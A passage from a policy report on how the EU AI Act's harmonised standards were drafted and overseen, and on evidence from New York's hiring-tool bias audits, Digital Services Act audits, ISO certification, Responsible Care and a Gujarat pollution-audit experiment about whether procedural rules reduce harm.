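More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies, most of which had only one. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees among the representatives.

The committee's survey seems to contradict this. In spring 2025 it sent a questionnaire to its 195 eligible participants, and 146 replied. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. A year earlier it had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

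Much of the disagreement may be about consultants. Corporate Europe Observatory counts them with the companies, which gives 55%. If all 24 consultants had described themselves as independent, the corporate share would be 38% and everyone else would have 62%. Consultants don't have to declare publicly whose interests they represent, so outsiders can't tell which count is more accurate. Both methods also have gaps, because people who want clients are more likely to advertise committee work online, and a quarter of the participants didn't answer the survey.

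Counting people doesn't show how much influence each has. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch. She had seen an expert from one country defend a comment by another country's expert who worked for the same company. An anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made nearly the same point, and said he or she later learned that they all had the same line manager. This is one person's account, but if it happens often, some of the apparent agreement between countries is agreement within a single company.

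Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, explained that a draft often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions, and that companies with an internal policy send it in. A company's AI policy will mostly consist of roles, reviews and records, since that is what such policies are for. This could produce a procedural standard without anybody deciding to be neutral about values.

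Civil society groups have less staff time for standards work. In *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, attributed their low participation to the time required, the cost and the unfamiliar procedures. It also doubted that standards bodies had enough expertise in fundamental rights. The Commission funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. On average, the trade union body ETUC gets €366,000 a year and the consumer group ANEC gets €1.37 million, for all their standards work, not only AI. All four follow JTC 21, though the Commission describes the environmental one as monitoring the committee more than taking part.

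Smith counts 17 partner and liaison organisations in JTC 21, including ETUC, ANEC and Equinet, the network of national equality bodies. They can comment on a draft, but only the national bodies vote. Some also have influence through the groups they lead. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, runs the working group that drafted the quality management and risk standards, and ETUC leads the group on inclusiveness.

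In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC says that it contributed to the work from the beginning and that the result is stronger protection for consumers against unfair AI. This appeared on CEN and CENELEC's own website, where much criticism would be unlikely. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC was more doubtful when she spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory. She asked how anyone could technically translate human rights into standards, and why private parties with a financial interest should do it. ETUC kept taking part, presumably because the standards would come out with or without it, so its participation isn't evidence that the unions think the compromise is a good one.

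### Whether a private committee may decide about rights

Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, researchers at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, observed that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. Earlier standards covered matters such as whether a toy catches fire. Gornet's 2024 paper *Too broad to handle* examines whether standards for single sectors could fix the shortcomings of general ones. General standards avoid value questions, such as how large a gap in hiring between groups is tolerable, partly because they are so broad.

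Committees tend to deal with such questions by specifying a process. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that this "can be unsatisfactory" because it makes an outcome harder to enforce. He also said that many participants prefer standards on best practice to enforceable requirements. If so, the standards left values open partly because one side wanted that. In the CV example, the union would have accepted a testing rule because it couldn't get a cap, while the employers' federation would have got roughly what it wanted.

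BEUC objects to the arrangement in principle. Its *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) calls for every new product law to be checked before it is proposed, to make sure that it doesn't delegate lawmaking to standards bodies. BEUC also wants laws to be specific enough to leave standards bodies little room for interpretation, a requirement that Article 9 doesn't meet in its present form.

The Commission answers that the law decides and the standards only supply technical detail. Its seven observers in JTC 21 explain the Act to the experts and point out problems early. After the Commission has reviewed and cited a standard, member states and the European Parliament can still formally object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation. The Commission also defends industry's presence, arguing that the work needs companies' expertise and that they are the main users of the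 standards.

This is a fair description of the safeguards, and they worked in one case, when the Commission refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001 for the Act's quality management duty. But they are designed to catch standards that contradict the law, and the law contains nothing on acceptable risk that a standard could contradict. The Commission says it can't interfere with technical content as long as the standard matches the legal requirements. If the largest tolerable gap is a technical matter, it is therefore left to the committee, but if it is a legal matter, under the checklist the committee must stay away from it. Either way, the provider ends up making the decision, and neither the legislators nor the committee has to take responsibility for it.

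With the Commission's help, the committee decided that each provider would be the first to judge how much discrimination is acceptable, rather than deciding this itself. The critics are therefore partly wrong about who gained power.

Public bodies can take such decisions without a standard. Napolitano cites two 2025 cases in which the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and then the French equality regulator found that Facebook's algorithm discriminated in how it showed job adverts. Both cases followed an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, which had found large gender differences in who saw the adverts. Neither body had to wait for a European committee to agree on a bias measure, but both acted after the adverts had been running, so their decisions give only limited help to a provider who wants to know in advance whether a tool is lawful.

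### Two court rulings on standards as law

Two judgments of the EU Court of Justice have made it hard to describe harmonised standards as purely technical advice, which a private committee could reasonably write behind closed doors.

The first, *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14), concerned a building in Dublin whose floors and walls cracked because the crushed rock beneath it contained pyrite and swelled. The builder, James Elliott, sued the rock's supplier. A harmonised standard covered that kind of rock, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the EU Court could interpret it. In October 2016 the Court held that it could, because the standard was part of EU law. A private body had written it, but at the Commission's request, under its supervision and to implement an EU law, and publication of the standard's reference gave it legal effects. The Court also pointed to the Commission's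 "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies, a phrase the European Ombudsman later quoted to the Commission.

In the case of the CV tool, a national court could ask the EU Court what a clause of EN 18286 requires, for instance whether a panel's signed opinion is a "suitable" measure for accepting test results. The judges' answer could tighten the standard, but they would find it harder to require a specific number where the text leaves that choice to the provider.

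The second case began when two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three of them on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell the texts. In March 2024 the Court ruled for the groups (C-588/21 P), finding an overriding public interest in disclosure because people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

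The Commission reads the judgment narrowly. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the judgment has covered EN 18286 since October 2026 but does not cover the drafts on risk and bias, the minutes, the agendas or the experts' contributions. The Commission adds that it would have to refuse access to such papers to protect CEN and CENELEC's business, unless an overriding public interest required their release. This reading is plausible because the judgment was about finished standards. But it means people can read a standard without seeing the reasons for it, and they can argue about the text only during the enquiry, which lasted about twelve weeks for the quality management standard.

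### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on operational aspects, which drafted the quality management and risk standards. In July, with that request still unanswered, the Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. It wanted the experts' affiliations and the committee's working documents made public and consultants to name their clients, and it suggested following the rules the Commission applies to its own expert groups. In August the Commission replied to the May request that it didn't hold the documents.

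Anjinho opened an inquiry in September 2025. The Commission replied in February 2026 that the expert-group rules on conflicts of interest would exclude every company that provides AI systems, and with them the expertise the committee needs. This is a good argument against barring people who have an interest, but a weaker one against asking them to declare it, since that wouldn't keep anyone out.

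In April the European Ombudsman wrote back that important issues remained (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She noted that the Court had not taken a position on whether the public interest also covers minutes and lists of participants, and asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

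The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and announced the result two days later. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) summarises the decision. She found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that its review of their standards was meaningful, and that it was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions.

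The Ombudsman, an independent official, inspected the Commission's files, including documents from the standards bodies, and supported the Commission's claim that it checks the substance. She agreed with the complainant that transparency matters for texts like these, but only in a non-binding suggestion. Her finding covered whether the Commission had administered the process properly, and she did not rule on whether a provider should be choosing its own limit on discrimination.

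The working documents would also help to settle whether neutrality led to the agreement. If CEN and CENELEC published the 1,288 comments on the quality management draft with the editor's answers, anyone could count how many countries objected to missing limits, how many to too much paperwork, and how many to bad drafting. The comments and answers on the risk and bias drafts will also be confidential under the current rules.

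## Compliance with procedural rules already in force

None of the AI Act's high-risk duties apply yet, so the closest evidence on how companies respond to such duties comes from two other rules. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. The EU's Digital Services Act requires annual independent audits of the largest online platforms, which published the first reports in late 2024. Both rules require companies to commission an audit and publish the result, but neither sets a passing score.

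A rule like this can go wrong in several ways, which need different remedies.

| Failure | With the CV tool | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| *Absence* | The employer never commissions a bias test | A reliable way to know whom the rule covers |
| *Poor execution* | The auditor tests invented applicants | Requirements for data and methods, and competent auditors |
| *Hollow compliance* | A sound test shows a six-point gap every year and nothing changes | A limit, or readers who can act on the result |
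| *Non-enforcement* | The authority never asks about the test | Staff, money and the will to use them |

When an authority fails to enforce a procedural rule, the organizations it covers are more likely to skip the procedure or carry it out poorly. Non-enforcement has less to do with hollow compliance, which stricter checks don't fix.

### New York's audit without a passing score

Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the audit results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median.

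*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), describes the law as a ban on using a tool without an audit and notices. An employer with the original CV tool, which has an impact ratio of 0.7, could publish that figure and keep using the tool, though other discrimination law would still apply. The law combines the testing rule from the CV example with publication, so it is also a rough trial of the disclosure that Laux and colleagues proposed.

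### Why a missing audit proves nothing

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched employers' websites as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants among 391 employers. The students often gave up after clicking through nearly twenty pages.

Wright and colleagues found audit reports from only 18 of 391 employers, but they don't conclude that the other 95% or so broke the law. An employer with no visible report may not use an automated hiring tool, or may use one that the law doesn't cover. It may have posted the audit somewhere obscure or emailed its notices to applicants. It may also have ignored the law, or paid for an audit and hidden the result. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, meaning that nobody outside the company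 can tell a violation from a lawful absence. The 18 reports would be a compliance rate of 90% if the law covered only 20 of the employers, and 6% if it covered 300.

Employers have a lot of freedom to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a CV tool's score 40% of the weight, experience 35% and references 25% needs an audit, but one that weights them 33%, 34% and 33% doesn't. Few employers write down such weights, so an employer's claim to "look at everything" is hard to disprove. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

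The published results also look suspiciously good. Wright and colleagues collected 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Yet people in the audit business told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below 0.8, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. If 100 employers commission audits and half get bad results, and all 50 with good results publish but only two of the others do, the public will see 52 reports, 96% of them favourable.

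An employer's lawyers might well advise against publishing a low ratio, because a rejected applicant who sues could use it as evidence. The city's maximum penalty of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, but an employer that put the chance of paying all of it at one in a hundred would expect to lose about $5,500. The federal government's retreat from the four-fifths rule in 2026 has made publishing somewhat less risky, but it may also have reduced the reason to fix a tool. Charlotte Burrows, the former EEOC chair, quoted in Hendrix (2026), calls disparate impact law "one of the few legal incentives" for getting automated hiring right. Strong discrimination law gives employers a reason to improve their tools but also a reason to hide bad results, which is easy when nobody knows who has to publish.

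### What the published audits measured

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. This took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no central list. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This fits the earlier finding of nine low ratios in 386 better than it seems to, because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being low, about half of all audits with 30 ratios would contain at least one low ratio. All of the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

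The bigger problem is that some of these ratios don't measure how the tools treat real people. The city allows "test data" where there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports used it. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores at random. Random scores put about half of each group above the median, so the impact ratio will be close to 1 whatever the tool does.

Three-quarters of the reports used real applicants, but the city also lets employers pool their data with that of others using the same tool. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance ignores the difference between a ratio for all jobs together and a ratio for each position. In this invented example, one tool screens for two jobs:

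| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 100 of 200 (50%) | 280 of 800 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Warehouse | 160 of 800 (20%) | 28 of 200 (14%) | 0.70 |
| Both together | 260 of 1,000 (26%) | 308 of 1,000 (31%) | 0.84 |

For each job, the tool selects women at 70% of the rate for men. When the jobs are pooled, women are selected at a higher rate than men because most women applied for the job with more places, so the ratio passes the four-fifths rule. An employer that published only the pooled figures would have followed the city's rules.

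Missing data creates a similar problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants hadn't given their race or sex, and auditors leave those people out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if the tool selected *s* of a group's *a* known applicants, and the race or sex of *x* other applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*).

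Suppose the CV tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.9, and 250 more applicants didn't state their sex. In the worst case, where all 250 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 180 out of 1,250, or 14.4%, and the ratio would be 0.72. If the tool selected them all, the women's rate would be 34.4%, above the men's 20%. Under the worst-case assumption, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. If the missing applicants resemble the known ones, the figure is 28%.

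Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small part of these problems to employers or auditors breaking the rules. Most of the poor execution was legal, so stricter enforcement alone wouldn't fix it. The city would have to forbid random scores, require a ratio for each position and limit missing data. It could do all of this without deciding how large a gap is acceptable.

### Enforcement that waits for complaints

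The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the Comptroller's December 2025 report. The city department responsible for enforcement mostly waited for complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to make test complaints, 75% of the calls were misdirected. An operator told one test caller to take the complaint to the employer.

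The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors and the way companies had posted the results. City staff hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Because all 32 companies had published an audit, the review couldn't show how many covered employers had published nothing.

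According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked resources. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to find out why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the problems the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and gains from stricter enforcement, but their account matches the law firm's.

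The low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance. If eight applicants had rung the helpline, two complaints might have reached the department. Most applicants would never have rung, because they don't know that a tool scored them or whether the law covers it.

Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) reports that the new administration began with hidden fees and subscription traps. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) then ordered a study of how these hiring tools affect employees. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that in October Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's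 *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. The city could therefore enforce the law much better than before, but it doesn't seem to have announced any penalty under it so far.

### Whether employers changed anything

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some New York employers stopped using these tools because of the law, even though nobody was enforcing it. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using them for New York jobs but kept them elsewhere. These changes may not have helped applicants, because the employers presumably went back to human recruiters, who may be more or less biased than the tools and whose selection rates nobody has to publish.

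Hollow compliance in the strict sense is hard to find in New York because it requires two successive sound audits that show the same problem. Of the 25 audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues found for 2023, only 13 were followed by one for 2024. The other employers may have dropped the tool or skipped the audit. Where there were two reports, some auditors had reused data from the same period, and few reports identified the version of the tool. Employers often overwrote the old report by posting the new one at the same address. Supporters of neutral standards expect comparable data to accumulate until people can agree on a limit, but in New York much of the data disappears after a year.

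### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that Article 37 requires an independent auditor to check each of these services against all its duties at least once a year with "a reasonable level of assurance", an accountant's term for high but not absolute confidence. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) quotes Article 37's three possible opinions, "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative". Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The service must then report what it did and justify rejecting any recommendation.

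Platforms rarely fail to publish the reports that the Digital Services Act requires. By early December 2025, nineteen services had published two rounds. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* lists two exceptions, Temu and XNXX, which may only have had later deadlines. The European Commission designates the platforms by name, so everyone knows who has to publish. Naming them is easier with a couple of dozen platforms than with thousands of employers, but the same approach might work for hiring if the duty fell on the few companies that sell hiring tools. The AI Act goes some way in this direction, because most of its duties fall on the provider.

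Some duties are easy to audit, such as keeping the supporting documents for a risk assessment for three years. Articles 34 and 35 are much harder to audit because they require platforms to identify and reduce "systemic risks" to fundamental rights, public health and elections, but set no measure of how much risk is too much. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) found that some audit reports disclosed the benchmarks, and that the platforms had defined these themselves. These platforms set the limits that the assessors checked, as the provider of the CV tool did.

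*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviews all nineteen reports from the first round of audits under the EU's Digital Services Act. EY, Deloitte and KPMG wrote seventeen of them. On systemic risk, auditors mostly checked whether the platform had documented a process and linked each risk to a safeguard. For example, a platform must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a "critical impact". An auditor would have needed a view on what counts as critical to object that a platform had skipped this assessment for a particular feature. At least three auditors instead recommended a clearer internal policy on when to make the assessment. Albert thinks such audits risk strengthening paperwork at the expense of real accountability.

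### Better scores, and one auditor who objected

Between the first two rounds of audits, positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%, according to KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026). KPMG audits platforms itself, so it has some interest in the system appearing to work well, but anyone can check the counts against the published audit reports.

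Part of the improvement may come from how opinions are counted. Auditors sometimes withhold an opinion, and KPMG's figures seem to leave these cases out, since its three categories add up to 100% in both years. If there were 100 opinions in the first year, and in the second year auditors withheld five of the eleven negative ones while nothing else changed, negative opinions would fall to 6 out of 95, or 6%, without any platform having improved. Positive ones would rise only to 76%, so this couldn't explain the whole change. Platforms may also have fixed easy things, such as missing policies. Liberties, a European network of civil liberties groups, looked at a harder subject, how platforms dealt with threats to elections and public debate. It compared their two sets of risk reports and found "no meaningful evolution".

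Auditors withhold opinions mainly because of guidance from an industry group, the European Contact Group. It advises them, in many cases, not to give a conclusion on a duty that the Commission is investigating, because the Commission may have evidence they haven't seen. Albert suspects that they also fear being contradicted later. In the first round of audits, this practice left AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok without an opinion on some of their systemic risk duties. An outside opinion would be most useful on such duties, because the Commission already suspects a breach.

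FTI Consulting, which audited the social network X, was the only auditor to give negative opinions on systemic risk. It didn't follow the guidance, and it found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X had referred to a separate assessment of its data risks but couldn't produce it. X rejected FTI's recommendations, arguing that the Commission was still investigating and might interpret the duties differently. For the second round of audits, X hired BDO, which followed the guidance and gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

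X's audit was more than a formality, but it led to no publicly visible changes. The Act requires a platform to explain why it rejects a recommendation. X could meet this requirement even if nobody accepted its explanation. It was also free to change auditors, which other EU audit rules sometimes require to protect independence.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules under the Act. It had opened the investigation in December 2023, about a year before the first audit reports came out, so the audits didn't prompt it, though they may have added evidence. When the Commission announced the fine, it was still investigating X's handling of systemic risk. By then, no penalty had clearly resulted from an auditor's finding.

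### What other people did with the published audits

Defenders of these rules can say that nobody should expect an audit alone to reform a company. Publishing audits gives journalists, courts and regulators information that they may take years to use.

In New York, researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union collected the published audits, and the 32 companies the city reviewed came from their lists. The Comptroller reviewed the same companies, found problems that the city had missed, and got the city to promise changes. If employers had sent their audits to the city confidentially, outsiders would have had nothing to check its single finding against. In Europe, *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) describes how the Commission and national regulators spent the year after the first round searching the platforms' reports for the most common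 risks. Readers know about X's dispute with FTI only because both had to publish.

In these cases, though, outsiders learned about poor audits, weak enforcement or recurring risks, and none ended with a less biased tool or a safer platform. A discrimination suit that began with a published impact ratio would be better evidence for this defence of procedural rules, but none seems to have become widely known. Wright and colleagues make a more modest case for Local Law 144. They think it does most good by making employers stop, measure and discuss what their tools do, and they cite the employers that gave up their tools.

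### What these studies can't measure

Some auditors used random scores, and X rejected its auditor's advice. Observers can establish these facts without a comparison group. But they can't tell from New York's audits or the platforms' reports whether the rules reduced discrimination or risk, because that depends on what would have happened without the rules.

A study of New York's law would need the same measurement before and after July 2023, both in New York and in a place without the law. Researchers could have sent matched pairs of CVs, identical except for the applicant's sex, to the same employers in New York and in nearby Newark, New Jersey. Suppose the gap in interview rates had fallen from six points to four in New York and from six to five in Newark. The New York figures alone would suggest that the law narrowed the gap by two points, while the comparison suggests one. The comparison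 could understate the law's benefit, since an employer that fixed its tool for New York might use the improved version in Newark too. Researchers can no longer collect the earlier data for New York, but they could still run such a study in a city that is about to pass a similar law.

The Digital Services Act is harder to study this way because its duties took effect for all the largest platforms at around the same time. Comparing the first round of audits with the second can't separate the effect of the audits from that of the Commission's investigations, which took place in the same months. Researchers could compare a platform's service inside the EU with its service elsewhere, provided the company hadn't changed both at once and was willing to share the data.

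## What management standards and paid auditors achieved in other industries

Some factories have used certified management standards and hired auditors for decades, so researchers can compare them with similar factories that had neither. In Gujarat, India, researchers chose by lottery which plants would get a reformed kind of audit. None of this evidence concerns AI, but it is the best available on whether checking a company improves results outsiders care about.

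### Why certified companies look better

Suppose 200 companies sell CV tools. A hundred of them are careful and narrow the gap between men and women by two points a year, with or without a standard. The other hundred never narrow it. If 80 of the careful companies and 20 of the careless ones buy a certificate, the certified group will narrow its gaps by an average of 1.6 points a year and the uncertified group by 0.4. The certificate will seem to narrow the gap by an extra 1.2 points a year, although it has no effect. This is *selection bias*, and it can distort any comparison between companies that chose a standard and companies that didn't.

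Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, used matching to reduce selection bias in their study of ISO 9001, the quality management standard. They estimated each company's chance of adopting the standard from its recorded characteristics, then compared adopters with non-adopters that had been about equally likely to adopt. In their sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Among the survivors, adopters also had faster growth in sales, jobs and pay. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not.

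The clearest benefits therefore went to the company and its staff, and the outcome closest to preventing harm barely changed. Even the survival result may have little to do with better quality, because some customers buy only from certified suppliers. Matching also can't account for unrecorded factors, such as an ambitious new manager who might both introduce ISO 9001 and keep the company alive.

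ISO 14001 is roughly the environmental counterpart of ISO 9001, the quality management standard. It requires policies, targets and audits but sets no limit on emissions. Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied nearly 3,700 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act and concluded that certified ones obeyed the law better than they would have without the standard. Their companion paper, *Covenants with weak swords*, analyzed more than 3,000 facilities and found that certified ones also cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. The title refers to ISO 14001's weak monitoring and penalties.

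Potoski and Prakash controlled for each facility's past compliance and tried to correct for the fact that facilities chose whether to join. That correction depends on how well they modeled why facilities join. Other research on ISO 14001 has produced mixed results. King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, linked certification to the need to reassure buyers who can't easily see how a factory works. A factory that starts selling abroad might seek a certificate and install cleaner machinery in the same year, for the same reason.

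Certified plants also differ a lot in how fully they follow the standard. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that certified firms in China chose how fully to comply, depending on their customers' preferences, how closely those customers monitored them and what penalties they expected. A firm could therefore be certified without fully following the standard, a gap known as policy-practice decoupling. Because a plant's environmental performance depends on how well it carries out the standard, an average for all certified plants can hide a real improvement at some of them and none at the rest.

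### A programme without limits or penalties

The American chemical industry created Responsible Care in 1989, after a gas leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and polls showed that the public no longer trusted chemical companies. Every member of the industry's trade association had to adopt the program's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the codes "set standards for inputs but not for outputs". Each company had to keep reducing its pollution, but it chose its own targets and assessed its own progress. The association had never expelled a member for falling short.

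King and Lenox used a public register of toxic emissions to follow 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that joined polluted more for their size and line of business than those that stayed out, so selection worked in the opposite direction from the CV example.

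Total toxic emissions in the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, but they also fell outside the programme, so members' falling emissions didn't prove that the programme worked. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 for members. When King and Lenox measured each company's progress relative to its industry, members again did worse, though the difference was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for fixed differences between companies. They were therefore more confident that the programme hadn't helped than that it had done harm. One explanation they offer is that membership acted as a "smoke screen" that made good and bad companies look alike and took the pressure off the bad ones.

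Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to deal with selection more directly. They needed something that pushed a company into the programme without affecting pollution at the plant they were studying, so they looked at the company's other plants. If local pressure on a plant in New Jersey leads its owner to join, the owner's plant in Louisiana joins too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant's pollution then changes relative to similar plants outside the programme, the programme is more likely to be the cause. This method fails if the owner copies cleaner technology from one plant to the other.

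*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier manuscript of the study, covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that the programme did not reduce pollution on average. In some versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution was 7–9% higher than it would otherwise have been. The published version, with 3,278 plants, estimated an increase of about 16%. The size of the estimate evidently depends on the sample and the model, but neither paper found an average reduction.

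From 2005, Responsible Care required third-party certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared member plants with others before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no discernible effect on emissions on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Because accidents are rare, the second study could have missed a modest benefit, but this is a less likely explanation for the emissions result.

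Compulsory planning has a better record than voluntary codes. In the 1990s, 14 American states passed laws that made plants review their use of toxic chemicals and set their own goals for reducing risk. The Massachusetts law that Coglianese and Lazer discussed is of this type. *Are management-based regulations effective?* compares about 31,000 plants in these states and elsewhere. Plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases more and took more steps to prevent pollution, although the benefit seems to have faded after about six years.

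Selection is less of a problem here because legislators decided which plants had to plan. The states may also have been pressuring polluters in other ways, and plants report their own releases. Even so, this is decent evidence that a procedural rule can reduce harm without setting a limit. The fading effect fits Coglianese and Lazer's model, in which plants make the changes that pay for themselves and then stop.

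### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures their pollution and reports to the state's Pollution Control Board. The Board could strike off a dishonest auditor and close a plant that broke the limits. But the plant chose and paid the auditor, and the average price was 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

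Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the Board to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these private audits. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the old rules. For the others, four things changed:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the one it got.
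2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
3. Staff from engineering colleges returned without warning to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

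Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules. The table shows the results for particulates, an air pollutant with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

| Share of plants | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules: above the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Old rules: just below it (75–100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |
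| New rules: just below it | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors apparently made up readings that were low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut false passes by about 80%, though the 39% in the last row is still well above the true figure.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules. So differences in which auditors volunteered for the new system don't explain the result.

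About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants from both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how much readings vary between plants). For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, that would be a drop of roughly 43 milligrams per litre from an average of 191, where the limit was 30. Most of the change was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

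The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only three percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which cut their pollution but mostly stayed above the limit. Duflo and colleagues explain that the Board mostly reserved severe penalties for the worst polluters, so only those plants had much to fear from an honest report. When the Board's own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

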